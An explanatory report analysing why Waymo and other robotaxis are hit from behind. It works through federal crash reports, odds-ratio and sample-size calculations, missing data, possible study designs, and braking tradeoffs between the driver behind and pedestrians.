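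The clearest case of surprise happened in Phoenix in May 2025, when a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat crossing the road and several cars ran into the Waymo and each other. The Waymo also hit the cat, which ran away. A human might also have braked hard. Waymo's report doesn't make clear whether the car could have detected the cat sooner and slowed more gently.

Understanding AI later reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and counted 48 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. It separately discussed a 49th such crash, which involved a dog.

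| What the Waymo was doing | Hits from behind |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |
| Slowing and changing lanes for a dog | 1 |

About half were at a sign, at a light or in a line of cars, which shows that many of the crashes would probably have happened to any car in the same place. But the mix of crashes can't rule out an additional problem with robotaxis, because in Jang's comparison of rear-end crashes, human-driven cars were stationary even more often than robotaxis were.

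Some federal reports describe crashes that the robotaxi's braking probably didn't cause. In Austin in December 2025, a pickup truck hit a car that was slowing behind a Waymo at a red light and pushed it into the Waymo, according to Waymo. Early one morning in September 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in an Atlanta turn lane when a driver moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

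A robotaxi can also be hit from behind before it finishes an ordinary stop. In Sunnyvale, California, in January 2026, a car hit a Waymo that had slowed to 1 mph for a red light, according to Waymo. A count that separates moving robotaxis from stopped ones would list this one as moving, although the driver behind had good reason to expect the stop.

### Moving off and stopping again

Several federal reports describe a pattern between the two extremes. A Waymo and the car behind it are both waiting. The Waymo starts moving, then slows or stops again, and the car behind hits it.

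| Report | Why the Waymo slowed or stopped again | Would most human drivers have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco, February 2026 | A pedestrian was in the crosswalk | Yes |
| Waymo, San Francisco, February 2026 | Oncoming traffic had priority over its left turn | Yes |
| Waymo, Culver City, May 2026 | The vehicle ahead had stopped in the intersection | Yes |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2026 | A pedestrian signal was flashing red | Many would, but some would roll through |
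| Waymo, Austin, December 2025 | It detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" | Only if they had seen or heard one |

These drivers were probably surprised in all five cases, since they had just seen the Waymo start moving. But in the first three, a careful human in the Waymo's place would have surprised them too. They had also started driving without checking that the road ahead of the Waymo was clear.

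The Phoenix crash comes closest of the five to fitting the popular theory that robotaxis get hit because they follow the law. A flashing red signal works much like a stop sign, so the Waymo had to stop before the crosswalk even though the cars ahead had moved on.

In the Austin crash, the robotaxi may have been wrong to stop. The report doesn't mention any emergency vehicle actually being there, and Understanding AI lists the crash as possible phantom braking. It puts another crash in the same category, in which a Waymo began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason.

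### Braking in moving traffic

The crash involving the dog happened in Phoenix in December 2025. The dog entered the road from the curb, and the Waymo slowed and began moving into the next lane. It was going 9 mph when a car hit it from behind. Its passenger went to the hospital with minor injuries, according to Waymo. The driver behind may not have been able to see the dog, and a car that slows and changes lanes at the same time is hard to predict.

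That same month, a Waymo in Los Angeles went through an intersection on a yellow light and then slowed beside a traffic island for a red light. The car behind hit it, according to Waymo. That driver had followed the Waymo through the yellow light and may not have expected another stop so soon, though the red light was visible to both.

A Zoox test car's prediction of what another driver would do may have contributed to a crash. The Zoox was in a left-turn lane when an oncoming car, also waiting to turn left, suddenly accelerated. The Zoox braked, and another vehicle hit it from behind. A human driver might have guessed that the oncoming car was just starting its turn, but the published account is too short to tell whether that guess would have been safe.

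These are the crashes in which the robotaxi's driving most plausibly played a part. How hard the car braked also matters most in these crashes, but none of these reports includes a figure for it.

### What the descriptions leave out

Robotaxi companies write the accounts of these crashes themselves. The federal form includes the car's speed and a word or two for its movement, such as "stopped", but not how hard it braked or how long before the crash it stopped.

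The written accounts can also leave out things that happened. Jang compared them with the boxes ticked on the same forms and found that, of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, at least 20 had a written account that didn't mention it. Since companies sometimes leave out even an airbag deployment, a phrase like "began slowing" is poor evidence that the car slowed gently.

The form has no place for the driver behind to give an account, so a driver who was watching the road can't describe what they expected. A driver who was looking at a phone is unlikely to admit it anyway. Li and colleagues found so little detail about how the rear-end crashes happened that they analyzed causes only for crashes between vehicles crossing or turning at intersections. For the rear-end crashes, they looked only at which street conditions tended to go with them.

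### Does slowing down raise the odds?

The best-known statistical evidence on braking comes from *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, which analyzed 96 San Francisco crashes in autonomous mode from 2018 to 2021. The researchers recorded the self-driving car as decelerating in 20 of them. The odds that a crash was rear-end were 1.49 times as high in those 20 as in the rest (95% interval 1.03 to 2.23). For example, if half of the other crashes were rear-end, about 60% of the crashes with deceleration would be.

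The study includes only crashes, not the times cars slowed down without being hit, so we can't conclude from it that slowing down made the cars 49% more likely to be hit from behind.

An invented example shows how misleading an odds ratio can be. Suppose a car meets the same kind of hazard a million times without slowing, and has 60 rear-end crashes and 60 of other types. The next million times it slows, which helps it avoid things in front, and it has 60 rear-end crashes but only 40 others. The odds of a crash being rear-end have risen from 60:60 to 60:40, an odds ratio of 1.5, even though slowing caused no extra rear-end crashes and prevented 20 others.

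Slowing down probably makes a rear-end crash more likely in any car. A comparison with the study's 84 crashes in which a human was driving the test car could have helped show whether slowing down adds more risk when software is driving. But the researchers coded deceleration as part of their information about test drivers taking over from the software, so it was absent from all 84. A crash in which the software braked hard and the test driver never took over would apparently not be coded as deceleration.

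Cruise had 79 of the 96 crashes, and its cars later turned out to have a braking fault, so the link may not apply to Waymo even if it is causal. The researchers also kept only the statistically significant factors out of 39 candidates, so a result that barely reaches significance could easily be due to chance.

Turning is a better comparison because the researchers recorded it for both kinds of driver. It raised the odds that a crash was rear-end by 67% when software was driving and by 30% when a human was. The larger increase for software would fit the theory that robotaxis hesitate more at turns, but the intervals around the two odds ratios (1.01 to 2.75 for software and 1.00 to 1.65 for humans) overlap too much to show a real difference.

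### Other reasons robotaxis might get hit

**Busy streets.** Waymo's own records suggest that location strongly affects how often its cars are hit from behind. The 14 real hits from behind around Phoenix work out to about 2.3 per million miles. Goodall found a rate of 10.4 for Waymo's test cars in California, mostly around Mountain View. Both rates include even the lightest contact. Newer software could explain some of the gap, but Goodall found no clear improvement over time, so different streets are a likelier explanation.

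Streets can't explain everything, though, because the human benchmark behind the Phoenix injury result already allows for where Waymo's cars drive.

**Night driving.** Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Drivers are more likely to be tired or drunk late at night, so a fleet that works those hours should be hit more often however well it brakes. Nobody has published how many of Waymo's miles are at night, so we can't calculate how much this matters. In the California reports, 26% of rear-end crashes were at night, compared with 32% of all crashes, so darkness doesn't seem to be especially associated with rear-end crashes.

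**Picking up and dropping off.** Four of the 49 recent serious hits from behind came after a Waymo had stopped for a passenger. Human taxi drivers make the same stops, often in equally awkward places, so these crashes may have more to do with taxi work than with software. But a robotaxi can also choose a bad place to stop, and at least one Waymo in San Francisco was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there, questions that may well have different answers.

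According to Waymo, one of the two most serious crashes in its first million driverless miles happened when a driver looking at a phone ran into a Waymo approaching a red light, as reported in The Verge Today's *Waymo self driving driverless crashes av*. But phones distract drivers behind every kind of car, so they can explain many individual crashes without explaining why robotaxis would be hit more often than other cars.

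Drivers staring at the robotaxi could explain that, but the crash reports don't record where the driver behind was looking, so they can't show whether this happens. If the effect is real, it should be strongest when robotaxis first arrive in a city and fade as people get used to them. Phoenix has had robotaxis the longest, so novelty is unlikely to cause extra crashes there.

Robotaxi crashes are reported more fully than human drivers' crashes. Ten of the 15 hits in Waymo's early account were at less than 6 mph, and human drivers often don't report crashes that minor. This difference in reporting probably explains a good part of the gap in comparisons with police records. It explains much less of the gap Goodall found, because his human rate didn't depend on drivers reporting their crashes.

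### How many crashes could surprising braking explain?

Teoh and colleagues also judged which vehicle mainly contributed to each crash. Of the 53 rear-end crashes they considered possibly reportable, the self-driving car was likely the main contributor in about seven (13%). It hit the vehicle ahead in only about three of the 53, so in at least four crashes it was likely the main contributor even though it was hit from behind. Those four are about 8% of the roughly 50 crashes in which a self-driving car was hit from behind. These figures cover all companies, with and without test drivers.

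The newer Waymo crashes give a similar figure. The strongest candidates for surprising braking are the crashes involving the dog, the possible emergency vehicle and the unexplained hazard lights, which make up three of the 49 hits from behind, or 6%. If surprising braking also caused every other crash that didn't happen at a sign, at a light or in a line of cars, the share would be about half. That is almost certainly too high, because some of those drivers were speeding or not looking. But some stops at signs and lights may also have been surprising, so half isn't a strict maximum.

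The true share of these crashes caused by surprising braking is probably much closer to 6% than to half. Cummings blamed about half of earlier crashes on cars detecting things that weren't there. If the share is 6%, eliminating all surprising braking would have reduced Waymo's 49 serious hits from behind to 46, a change too small to notice in its crash rate.

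## What data would settle the question?

Records that mostly exist already could settle how often Waymo's robotaxis are hit from behind. Establishing why robotaxis are hit requires records of how hard they brake, why they brake and how close the car behind is, and operators publish almost none of that. Judging whether a robotaxi was driving legally requires the same records, plus records of what its software had detected before it braked.

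### What a fair count needs

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is a guide to comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, written by researchers from Waymo, Cruise, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurer Swiss Re and several universities. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The guide makes fifteen recommendations on the quality of a comparison, openness about its methods, and how far its conclusions may go. It divides these into specific items, most of which it labels "required" or "recommended". A study must allow for differences in how crashes are reported for the two groups, count crashed vehicles in both, and test whether chance could explain the result.

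Two of the checklist's choices suit hits from behind poorly. First, it recommends rather than requires adjusting for where and when the two groups drive. That seems too weak, because the rate of being hit from behind varies so much from one kind of street to another. Second, it favors methods that make self-driving cars look worse where doubt remains. This guards against a false claim that robotaxis are safe, but in a study of whether they get hit more often, it would count every doubtful crash as evidence that they do. Such a study should report the result both with and without the doubtful crashes.

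#### Struck and striking

Waymo (2025) offers a downloadable list of its driverless crashes, with each crash's location and whether it involved a reported injury or an airbag deployment. The list puts all front-to-rear crashes in one category, so it doesn't separate the Waymos that were hit from those that hit the car ahead. But each entry gives the number of the matching federal report, which records the contact points on the vehicles. Jang used those contact points to work out who hit whom. Doing the same for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes through June 2026 would probably take a few days, and it could replace the 87% share assumed in the earlier estimate with a real count.

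#### One severity threshold

Both sides of the comparison also need the same definition of a crash. Reading the companies' crash accounts and guessing whether someone would have called the police is slow, and a language model doesn't yet do it reliably. Jang edited 50 accounts in ways that should not have changed the model's verdict, but about 18% of the edits changed it. Renaming the company changed it 14% of the time.

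A more objective threshold would be how much the impact changed a vehicle's speed. Event data recorders that meet the federal standard have to save data once the speed changes by 5 mph. When a car runs into a stationary car of the same weight, the speed of each changes by roughly half the impact speed, so a 5 mph threshold would include hits from behind at about 10 mph or more. This measure doesn't depend on what the sensors cost, whether anyone was in the robotaxi or who called the police. But police databases mostly lack it, so the crash rate for human drivers would have to come from cars with recording equipment, which have driven far fewer miles.

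#### Miles, and what kind of miles

Comparing crash rates fairly requires a fleet's mileage by road type, not just its total mileage. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows why, using Tesla's figures. Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, appeared to crash 43% less often per mile than Teslas using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But 93% of the Autopilot miles were on freeways, where crashes are rarer. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the difference shrank to 10%.

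Robotaxi miles need a similar breakdown by place. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that Waymo's early testing in San Francisco was mostly in areas where human drivers had a lower crash rate than in the city as a whole. After the commercial launch, Waymo's cars moved to busier areas, and human drivers' crash rate on a matching mix of streets was more than 30% above the citywide rate.

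The mileage data should also give the month, so that researchers can match the miles to software versions and to the June 2025 change in federal reporting rules. They should include the hour and whether anyone was aboard, since night driving and empty cars can both skew the comparison.

Waymo publishes detailed location data for its driverless miles, in map cells of about half a square mile, but doesn't break the miles down by hour or by whether the car had passengers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) still uses a rougher estimate of Waymo's mileage, interpolating between the milestones the company has announced.

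Counts of hits from behind can't replace the missing mileage data, because the rate of those hits is what is in dispute. This substitution may be unreliable even for ordinary cars. According to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, a large American study found that cars with automatic emergency braking may be hit from behind slightly less often per mile than cars without it.

#### Human ride-hail drivers

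The ideal human comparison would be with Uber and Lyft drivers, who work the same busy streets and also stop to pick people up. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, attempted this for San Francisco using reports that the companies had to file with a state regulator. Uber's data for 2020 were 99.99% complete, but Lyft's were only 30% complete. A year later, both companies had redacted so much as confidential that each one's data were only about 30% complete. The reports also have no common severity threshold and probably miss minor crashes, as Scanlon and colleagues note in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

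Another source is a fleet of ride-hail cars with recording equipment, which drove about 5.6 million miles in San Francisco. In the Insurance Institute's study, human drivers were hit from behind 0.43 times per million miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had only two or three police-reportable hits from behind. Even if the true rate in San Francisco were several times higher, the recordings could give a reasonably reliable rate only for light bumps.

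### How many miles are enough?

Suppose the human struck rate is exactly 0.43 per million miles. Over *M* million miles at a human rate *h*, one would expect *h* × *M* hits, and chance typically moves such a count up or down by about its square root. If the true rate ratio is *R*, the expected count for robotaxis is *R* × *h* × *M*. To detect the difference reliably, the gap between the two expected counts has to be large compared with the chance variation in both:

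(*R* − 1) × *h* × *M* = 1.96 × √(*h* × *M*) + 0.84 × √(*R* × *h* × *M*)

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that is real. Solving for *M* gives

*M* = (1.96 + 0.84 × √*R*)² / (*h* × (*R* − 1)²)

For a doubling, √2 is 1.41, so the bracket is 1.96 + 1.19, or 3.15. Its square is 9.92, and dividing by 0.43 gives 23 million miles. (For a reduction, the left side of the first equation becomes 1 − *R*, and the solution is the same.)

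| True robotaxi rate | Miles needed | Hits expected at the human rate | Hits expected at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the human rate | 23 million | 10 | 20 |
| 50% higher | 83 million | 36 | 54 |
| 20% higher | 480 million | 208 | 249 |
| 40% lower | 99 million | 43 | 26 |

The formula assumes that crash counts follow a bell curve, which makes its mileage estimates slightly too low when the counts are small. An exact calculation raises the first figure to about 26 million miles and changes the larger ones by a smaller percentage.

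The Insurance Institute's study covered 50 million miles, which was plenty to detect a doubling but only about half of what it takes to reliably confirm a 40% reduction. It isn't surprising, then, that its estimated 40% reduction fell just short of statistical significance. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, enough to detect an increase of about 27% or more if the fleet's few freeway miles are excluded. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 480 million around mid-2027.

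Waymo as a whole has now driven enough miles to reveal a large difference, but someone still has to sort the crashes since 2024 the way the Insurance Institute sorted the earlier ones. If Waymo's true rate is 0.60 times the human rate, there should be about 70 police-reportable hits from behind in 271 million miles, compared with 117 at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.8, well below 1.

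#### When more miles don't help

Assuming that the human rate is exactly known ignores only a small amount of random error, because the Insurance Institute's figure comes from more than 96,000 crashes. The larger problem is that the rate may not fit the streets where robotaxis drive. When Waymo adjusted its human benchmarks in 2024 to match where its cars drove, they rose by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash. An error of that size could hide a real 20% increase or create a false one, and another billion robotaxi miles wouldn't correct it.

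At the same human rate, detecting a 50% increase in Phoenix alone would take 83 million miles there, and the Insurance Institute had data on 28 million. Rarer crashes require more miles. In the rough estimate from Waymo's figures, human drivers would be hit from behind in about 29 airbag crashes over 271 million miles. At that rate, detecting a 50% increase would take about 340 million miles.

The software also changes while the miles add up. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, the whole fleet would have to run one version for about five months to reach 83 million miles, and for well over two years to reach 480 million. Researchers can combine data from several versions, but the result is then an average across cars that may brake quite differently.

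With so many cities, versions and crash types, a researcher could also keep looking until some combination was statistically significant. Scanlon and colleagues recommend choosing the time period before the analysis and, while the fleet has driven few or no miles, publishing the benchmark and a calculation of the miles needed. All five work for Waymo, so their advice also applies to their employer. Following it would have removed most of the worry that the Phoenix injury result is due to chance.

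### Testing whether the braking is the cause

For each rear-end collision, an investigator would want both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them, and the robotaxi's braking over roughly the last ten seconds before impact, along with the software's reason for any braking. The robotaxi can record all of this, but not whether the driver behind was paying attention.

The same records are essential for braking that didn't end in a crash, by both robotaxis and human drivers. Any car that slows down runs some risk of being hit, and without these records researchers can't tell whether robotaxis add to that risk.

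#### Crashes per hard-braking event

The simplest study would count how often robotaxis brake harder than some threshold, such as the 0.4 g that NHTSA used in its questions to Zoox, and how many of those events end with a hit from behind. It would then do the same for human drivers, comparing events with similar speeds and similar gaps to the vehicle behind.

NHTSA's investigation of Cruise, which found about 1.3 crashes per 1,000 hard-braking events, shows that this is feasible. If 1.3 were the known human rate, about 7,600 robotaxi events would be enough to detect a doubling, using the formula above with events in place of miles. A large fleet could probably collect that many quickly. But NHTSA had no comparable human rate, so nobody could tell whether 1.3 was high.

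This design is weak because it ignores how often the car brakes. In this invented example, each hard stop by a robotaxi is half as risky as one by a human, but hard braking still gets the robotaxis hit more often per mile because they do it more than twice as often.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking events per million miles | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Hits from behind per 10,000 events | 1 | 0.5 |
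| Hits from behind per million miles | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A study of hard braking has to report both hard-braking events per mile and crashes per event. It would still miss a robotaxi that slows gently to a stop where no human driver would, because that braking never crosses the threshold for an event.

#### Before and after a software change

A robotaxi company can change how its whole fleet brakes with a software update. If the cars are then hit from behind less often on the same streets, the old braking was probably a cause. This test compares the fleet with itself, so it doesn't require finding comparable human drivers.

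Crashes are too rare for it, though. If surprising braking causes half of all hits from behind and an update eliminates it, a company would need about 110 million miles before the update and another 110 million after it. If surprising braking causes only 6%, which is closer to what the crash descriptions suggest, it would need nearly 10 billion miles on each side. (These figures are larger than those in the table because both rates are now uncertain.)

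A more common event, such as the driver behind having to brake very hard, would be a better outcome to measure. In Britain, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* proposes recording seven categories of event, from collisions and near-collisions down to violations of road rules. If near-collisions from behind were ten times as common as police-reportable hits, researchers could detect a 20% increase in about 48 million miles instead of 480 million. But near-collisions are useful here only if they predict collisions, and an update could make near-collisions rarer without preventing the crashes in which the driver behind never looked up.

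Other things change along with the software. One release may contain hundreds of changes, the fleet may expand into new neighborhoods, and local drivers get used to the cars. Companies also tend to fix a problem just after a run of crashes, when crashes would probably have become less frequent anyway. By Zoox's account, its two braking problems last occurred in April 2024, but it didn't update its test cars until July, so their absence afterward is weak evidence that the fix worked.

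A company could avoid most of this by giving the update to a random half of its cars for a few weeks. Both halves would then drive the same streets in the same weather, with the same commuters behind them.

#### Human drivers at the same spot

The third design compares robotaxis with human drivers who pass through the same place in the same situation. At a right turn on red, for example, researchers could record how many cars of each kind stop, creep forward and stop again, how hard they brake the second time, and how close the car behind gets. A camera on a pole would be enough, so outsiders could collect the data without a company's permission. Waymo could do it on a much larger scale, because its cars' sensors record the human drivers around them all day.

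This would answer some questions that crash reports don't, such as whether robotaxis hesitate more at turns than human drivers. It would work less well for the most suspicious cases. If a robotaxi stops for steam from a manhole and no human driver ever does, there is no human stop to compare it with. Camera footage also can't always show whether two drivers saw the same thing, so a robotaxi that brakes for a cyclist hidden from the camera will look as if it braked for nothing.

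Unusual braking also isn't necessarily dangerous. A study of this kind could find that robotaxis brake earlier than humans at a certain crosswalk, but only data on crashes or close calls could show that this gets them hit. The second and third designs would be fairly convincing together. If robotaxis stopped twice at right turns far more often than humans did, and a randomly assigned update reduced both the second stops and the close calls from behind, it would be hard to blame those close calls on anything but the second stops.

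### Judging whether the braking was lawful and reasonable

To decide whether a robotaxi broke a traffic rule by braking, a reviewer needs to know what the signals, signs and lane markings required, whether the brake lights worked, and how long the car stayed stopped. Video and a basic log would usually be enough.

To decide whether the braking was reasonable, the reviewer would also need to know what the sensors had detected by the time the car braked, how likely the software estimated a collision to be, whether gentler braking would have been enough, and whether the software had accounted for the vehicle behind.

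Someone who knows that a child at the curb never moved, or that a motorcyclist was hurt, will find it hard to fairly judge the decision to brake. To reduce this hindsight bias, a study could show several reviewers recordings that end at the moment of braking, mix in recordings of human drivers, and hide which cars drove themselves. The reviewers' disagreements would also show how much of the legality claim rests on a standard that people don't share.

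California can now request some of this information. Besides the police notices that began in July 2026, the DMV can send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" that requires it to submit information about traffic violations or risky vehicle behavior, according to Inside Global Tech. That could cover cases of unneeded braking that no police officer saw, but the public wouldn't see the information unless the DMV published it.

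### What the Insurance Institute wants NHTSA to collect

Teoh and colleagues concluded that reading crash accounts one by one, as they did, can't continue as fleets grow. Their 2026 study proposes several changes to the federal data:

- a marker for the most complete and recent report on each crash, so that researchers don't have to remove duplicates themselves
- limits on redaction, including a ban on blacking out a whole account
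- standard codes for damage, such as a scratched bumper or a broken sensor, in place of phrases like "minor damage"
- the crash-type and injury codes that NHTSA already uses for human drivers' crashes
- who or what was driving immediately before impact, with remote driving kept separate from remote advice
- compulsory mileage reports by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles kept apart

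The crash-type codes would help most with hits from behind because they distinguish the striking vehicle from the struck one and show whether the vehicle in front was stopped, moving slowly or slowing down. If companies also had to report mileage, anyone could quickly calculate how often each company's vehicles are hit from behind per mile driven.

The data on human drivers also need improvement. Teoh and colleagues ask states to record coordinates consistently for every crash, because many California records lack them and the researchers had to match city names to maps instead.

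These proposals would do much to settle the frequency claim, though they don't include mileage by hour or by whether the car had passengers. They would do little to settle the cause claim, because none would add data on the robotaxi's braking, the gap to the vehicle behind or the reason it braked, and a crash database by definition leaves out stops that didn't lead to a crash.

### Who has the data, and why they keep it

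| Data | Who has it | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless miles by place | Waymo | Yes |
| Other companies' driverless miles | Each company | Little or none |
| Miles by hour and by whether the car had passengers | Each company | No |
| Which vehicle hit which | NHTSA | Yes, by going through the reports |
| Speed, braking and gap before each crash | Each company | Rarely |
| Hard braking that didn't end in a crash | Each company, and NHTSA for the cases it has investigated | Only a few totals |
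| Ride-hail drivers' crashes and miles | Uber, Lyft and a California regulator | In part, with heavy redactions |

Companies cite competition and privacy as reasons for keeping data to themselves. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study of twelve employees of self-driving companies, found that they saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. Crash and near-crash recordings are expensive to collect and reveal which situations are difficult for a company's software, so a rival could learn from them for free. Scanlon and colleagues warn that detailed GPS records of individual trips could expose sensitive information, and suggest releasing totals for small areas instead.

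Both are good reasons to withhold raw recordings, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A fleet's rate of hard braking per million miles doesn't reveal where any passenger went, and a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build a better car. But it might help a lawyer argue that a robotaxi brakes too readily, which is probably part of why companies don't volunteer it.

If every company had to publish the same totals, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so. California has moved toward this with new rules that require data on miles traveled and hard braking. Under the old rules, as Chen and Shladover noted, a company no longer had to report its mileage to the DMV once it moved from testing to commercial service. California DMV (2026) includes a template for braking events among the reports due from companies that test with a driver.

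The state has also dropped its disengagement reports, which covered every time the self-driving mode was switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies testing with a driver now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degraded system led to it. They may therefore not report a test driver overriding needless braking by software that is otherwise working normally, so the braking reports matter more. How useful the braking reports are for testing the claim about cause will depend on whether they cover driverless cars in commercial service and whether they record how close the vehicle behind was.

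## Should robotaxis brake less readily, or can the risk be reduced in other ways?

Robotaxis should brake less for things that aren't hazards, but making them slower to brake in general would probably do more harm than good. Automatic brakes on the cars behind them are likely to prevent more rear-end crashes than any change to the robotaxis.

### What a few more rear-end crashes might buy

Front-to-rear crashes made up 36% of US police-reported crashes with property damage or minor injury, but only 8% of fatal ones. They had about a sixth as many fatal crashes per minor crash as other types did. A few more of them may therefore be acceptable in exchange for fewer collisions with pedestrians and at intersections.

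According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 475 fewer injury crashes at intersections and with pedestrians over 271.3 million driverless miles than the human benchmark predicts. If other drivers had rear-ended them at twice the rate for human-driven cars, that would have added only about 85 injury crashes.

This comparison overstates the benefit of hard braking, though, because much of the improvement at intersections presumably comes from never running red lights, speeding or driving drunk, none of which requires sudden stops. Measuring the benefit of braking readily would require comparing the present software with the same software set to brake slightly less readily. Waymo could run that comparison in simulation, but it hasn't published one.

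The driver behind also never agreed to take on this risk. That driver doesn't benefit from the ride, has no say in how the software weighs the risks, and will probably get most of the blame for a crash. But pedestrians didn't choose to share the street with robotaxis either, and they have no car around them for protection. The driver behind can at least leave more space, although their passengers have no control over that. The objection is stronger when a company makes its cars brake readily to limit its own liability, because the people behind then take on risk without anyone in front becoming safer.

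Motorcyclists have a stronger complaint, as the crashes that led to the Zoox recall showed. Overall, however, Waymo's cars had 8 injury crashes with motorcycles, compared with 43 expected from human drivers. Even if all eight riders had hit the back of a braking Waymo, which is unlikely, that would still be far fewer than the 43 crashes of all kinds expected from human drivers. The count leaves out any rider who fell while swerving to avoid a Waymo and never touched it.

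None of this justifies braking for a plastic bag. That stop puts the people behind at risk and protects nobody.

### Changing how the robotaxi brakes

#### Better classification

Suppose better sensors and software raised *d′*, which measures how well a car tells hazards from harmless things, from 1.65 in the earlier example to 3. The car could still miss only 1% of hazards while braking for 25% of harmless things instead of 75%.

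Classifying objects more accurately would mostly require engineering work, more sensors and a lot of testing on rare objects. But even a perfect classifier couldn't predict whether a child at the curb was about to run into the road.

#### Slowing earlier and more gently

A robotaxi that detects the child from far enough away can slow from 30 to 20 mph before reaching the child. Slowing at 1 meter per second squared takes about four and a half seconds and 50 meters, which gives the driver behind plenty of time to notice. If the child then runs out, the robotaxi needs less than half the braking distance it would have needed at 30 mph.

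The driver behind benefits from the lower speed too, at least if they don't shorten the gap. A 16-meter gap takes 1.2 seconds to cover at 30 mph but 1.8 seconds at 20 mph, which is enough for a surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react.

Each of these slowdowns delays the robotaxi by about a second and a half by the time it is back at 30 mph. One delay is negligible, but they add up on a street full of pedestrians, and an impatient driver may respond by tailgating. A robotaxi also can't slow early for a cyclist who appears from behind a bus.

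Leaving more room in front helps in a similar way. Suppose a robotaxi is following a car at 30 mph when that car makes an emergency stop at 7 meters per second squared. If the robotaxi reacts in half a second, it must brake at about 4 meters per second squared with a headway of 1.2 seconds, but only 2.5 with a headway of 2.2 seconds.

A robotaxi can also leave too much space ahead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind another vehicle. Autoware never hit the vehicle, but its smallest headway in each run ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, compared with the test's upper limit of 2.2 seconds for normal driving. At 30 mph, the median of 8.5 seconds is about 114 meters. In city traffic, other drivers would keep filling that space, and each cut-in could make the car slow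 down again. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the larger gaps Waymo's cars leave may partly explain why people cut in so close in front of them.

#### Taking account of the car behind

When a planner decides how to brake, it can account for how likely the robotaxi is to be hit from behind and how much harm that would do, as the braking rule in an earlier section does. The simplest way to use this information is to brake no harder than necessary. If the robotaxi has 40 meters to stop and a motorcycle is close behind, it doesn't need to stop in 13 meters.

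The problem is harder when the robotaxi needs all of the available distance to stop. One compromise is to brake gently for a moment so that the brake lights come on before the hard stop. The table shows the effect at 30 mph with a surprised driver 16 meters behind. The robotaxi brakes at 3 and then 7 meters per second squared, and the driver behind starts braking at 7 after 1.5 seconds.

| Gentle braking before the hard stop | Robotaxi's stopping distance | Speed at which the driver behind hits it | Speed at which it hits a pedestrian 12.8 m ahead |
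|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 m | 17 mph | Stops just in time |
| 0.3 s | 15.0 m | 11 mph | 12 mph |
| 0.5 s | 16.4 m | 5 mph | 16 mph |

Giving the driver behind an extra half second to react would nearly prevent the rear-end collision, but the robotaxi would then hit the pedestrian, who has much less protection. Braking in stages makes sense when there is distance to spare or the hazard is doubtful, but it is very dangerous when someone is already in the road.

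If a robotaxi brakes less hard whenever someone follows it closely, a tailgater makes the road more dangerous for pedestrians. A company would also find it very hard to explain to an injured pedestrian's family that its software had braked less hard to protect a tailgater. That may be a reason to limit how much weight the planner can give the vehicle behind, but not to ignore that vehicle.

#### Signals to the rear

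A robotaxi could warn the driver behind before it brakes, for example with a distinctive light when its software estimates that a stop is likely. In the 30 mph example, the surprised driver was 0.3 seconds too slow to avoid the crash, so even a short warning might be enough.

A light warning of a possible hard stop would have to look different from ordinary brake lights, because drivers often see those without braking themselves. If it came on whenever there was a 10% chance of a hard stop, nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms, and regular commuters would soon learn to ignore it. Rules on vehicle lighting may also restrict what a company can add, and the light would not help if the driver behind was looking at a phone.

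### Driving more like a human

The most direct way for a robotaxi to avoid surprising people is to copy human driving habits where they are legal, such as driving through a yellow light when stopping would take hard braking. This has little downside. Even a car that never hits anything can drive differently from what people expect. In the Autoware tests, the car typically took 2 seconds to start moving after the car ahead did, which the researchers class as conservative rather than normal. A driver behind who sees the traffic move off may start before the robotaxi does.

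Rolling through stop signs is harder to defend. It would make a robotaxi more predictable to the driver behind, but it would endanger pedestrians who trust the car to stop. The company would also be choosing to break the law with every car in its fleet.

#### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

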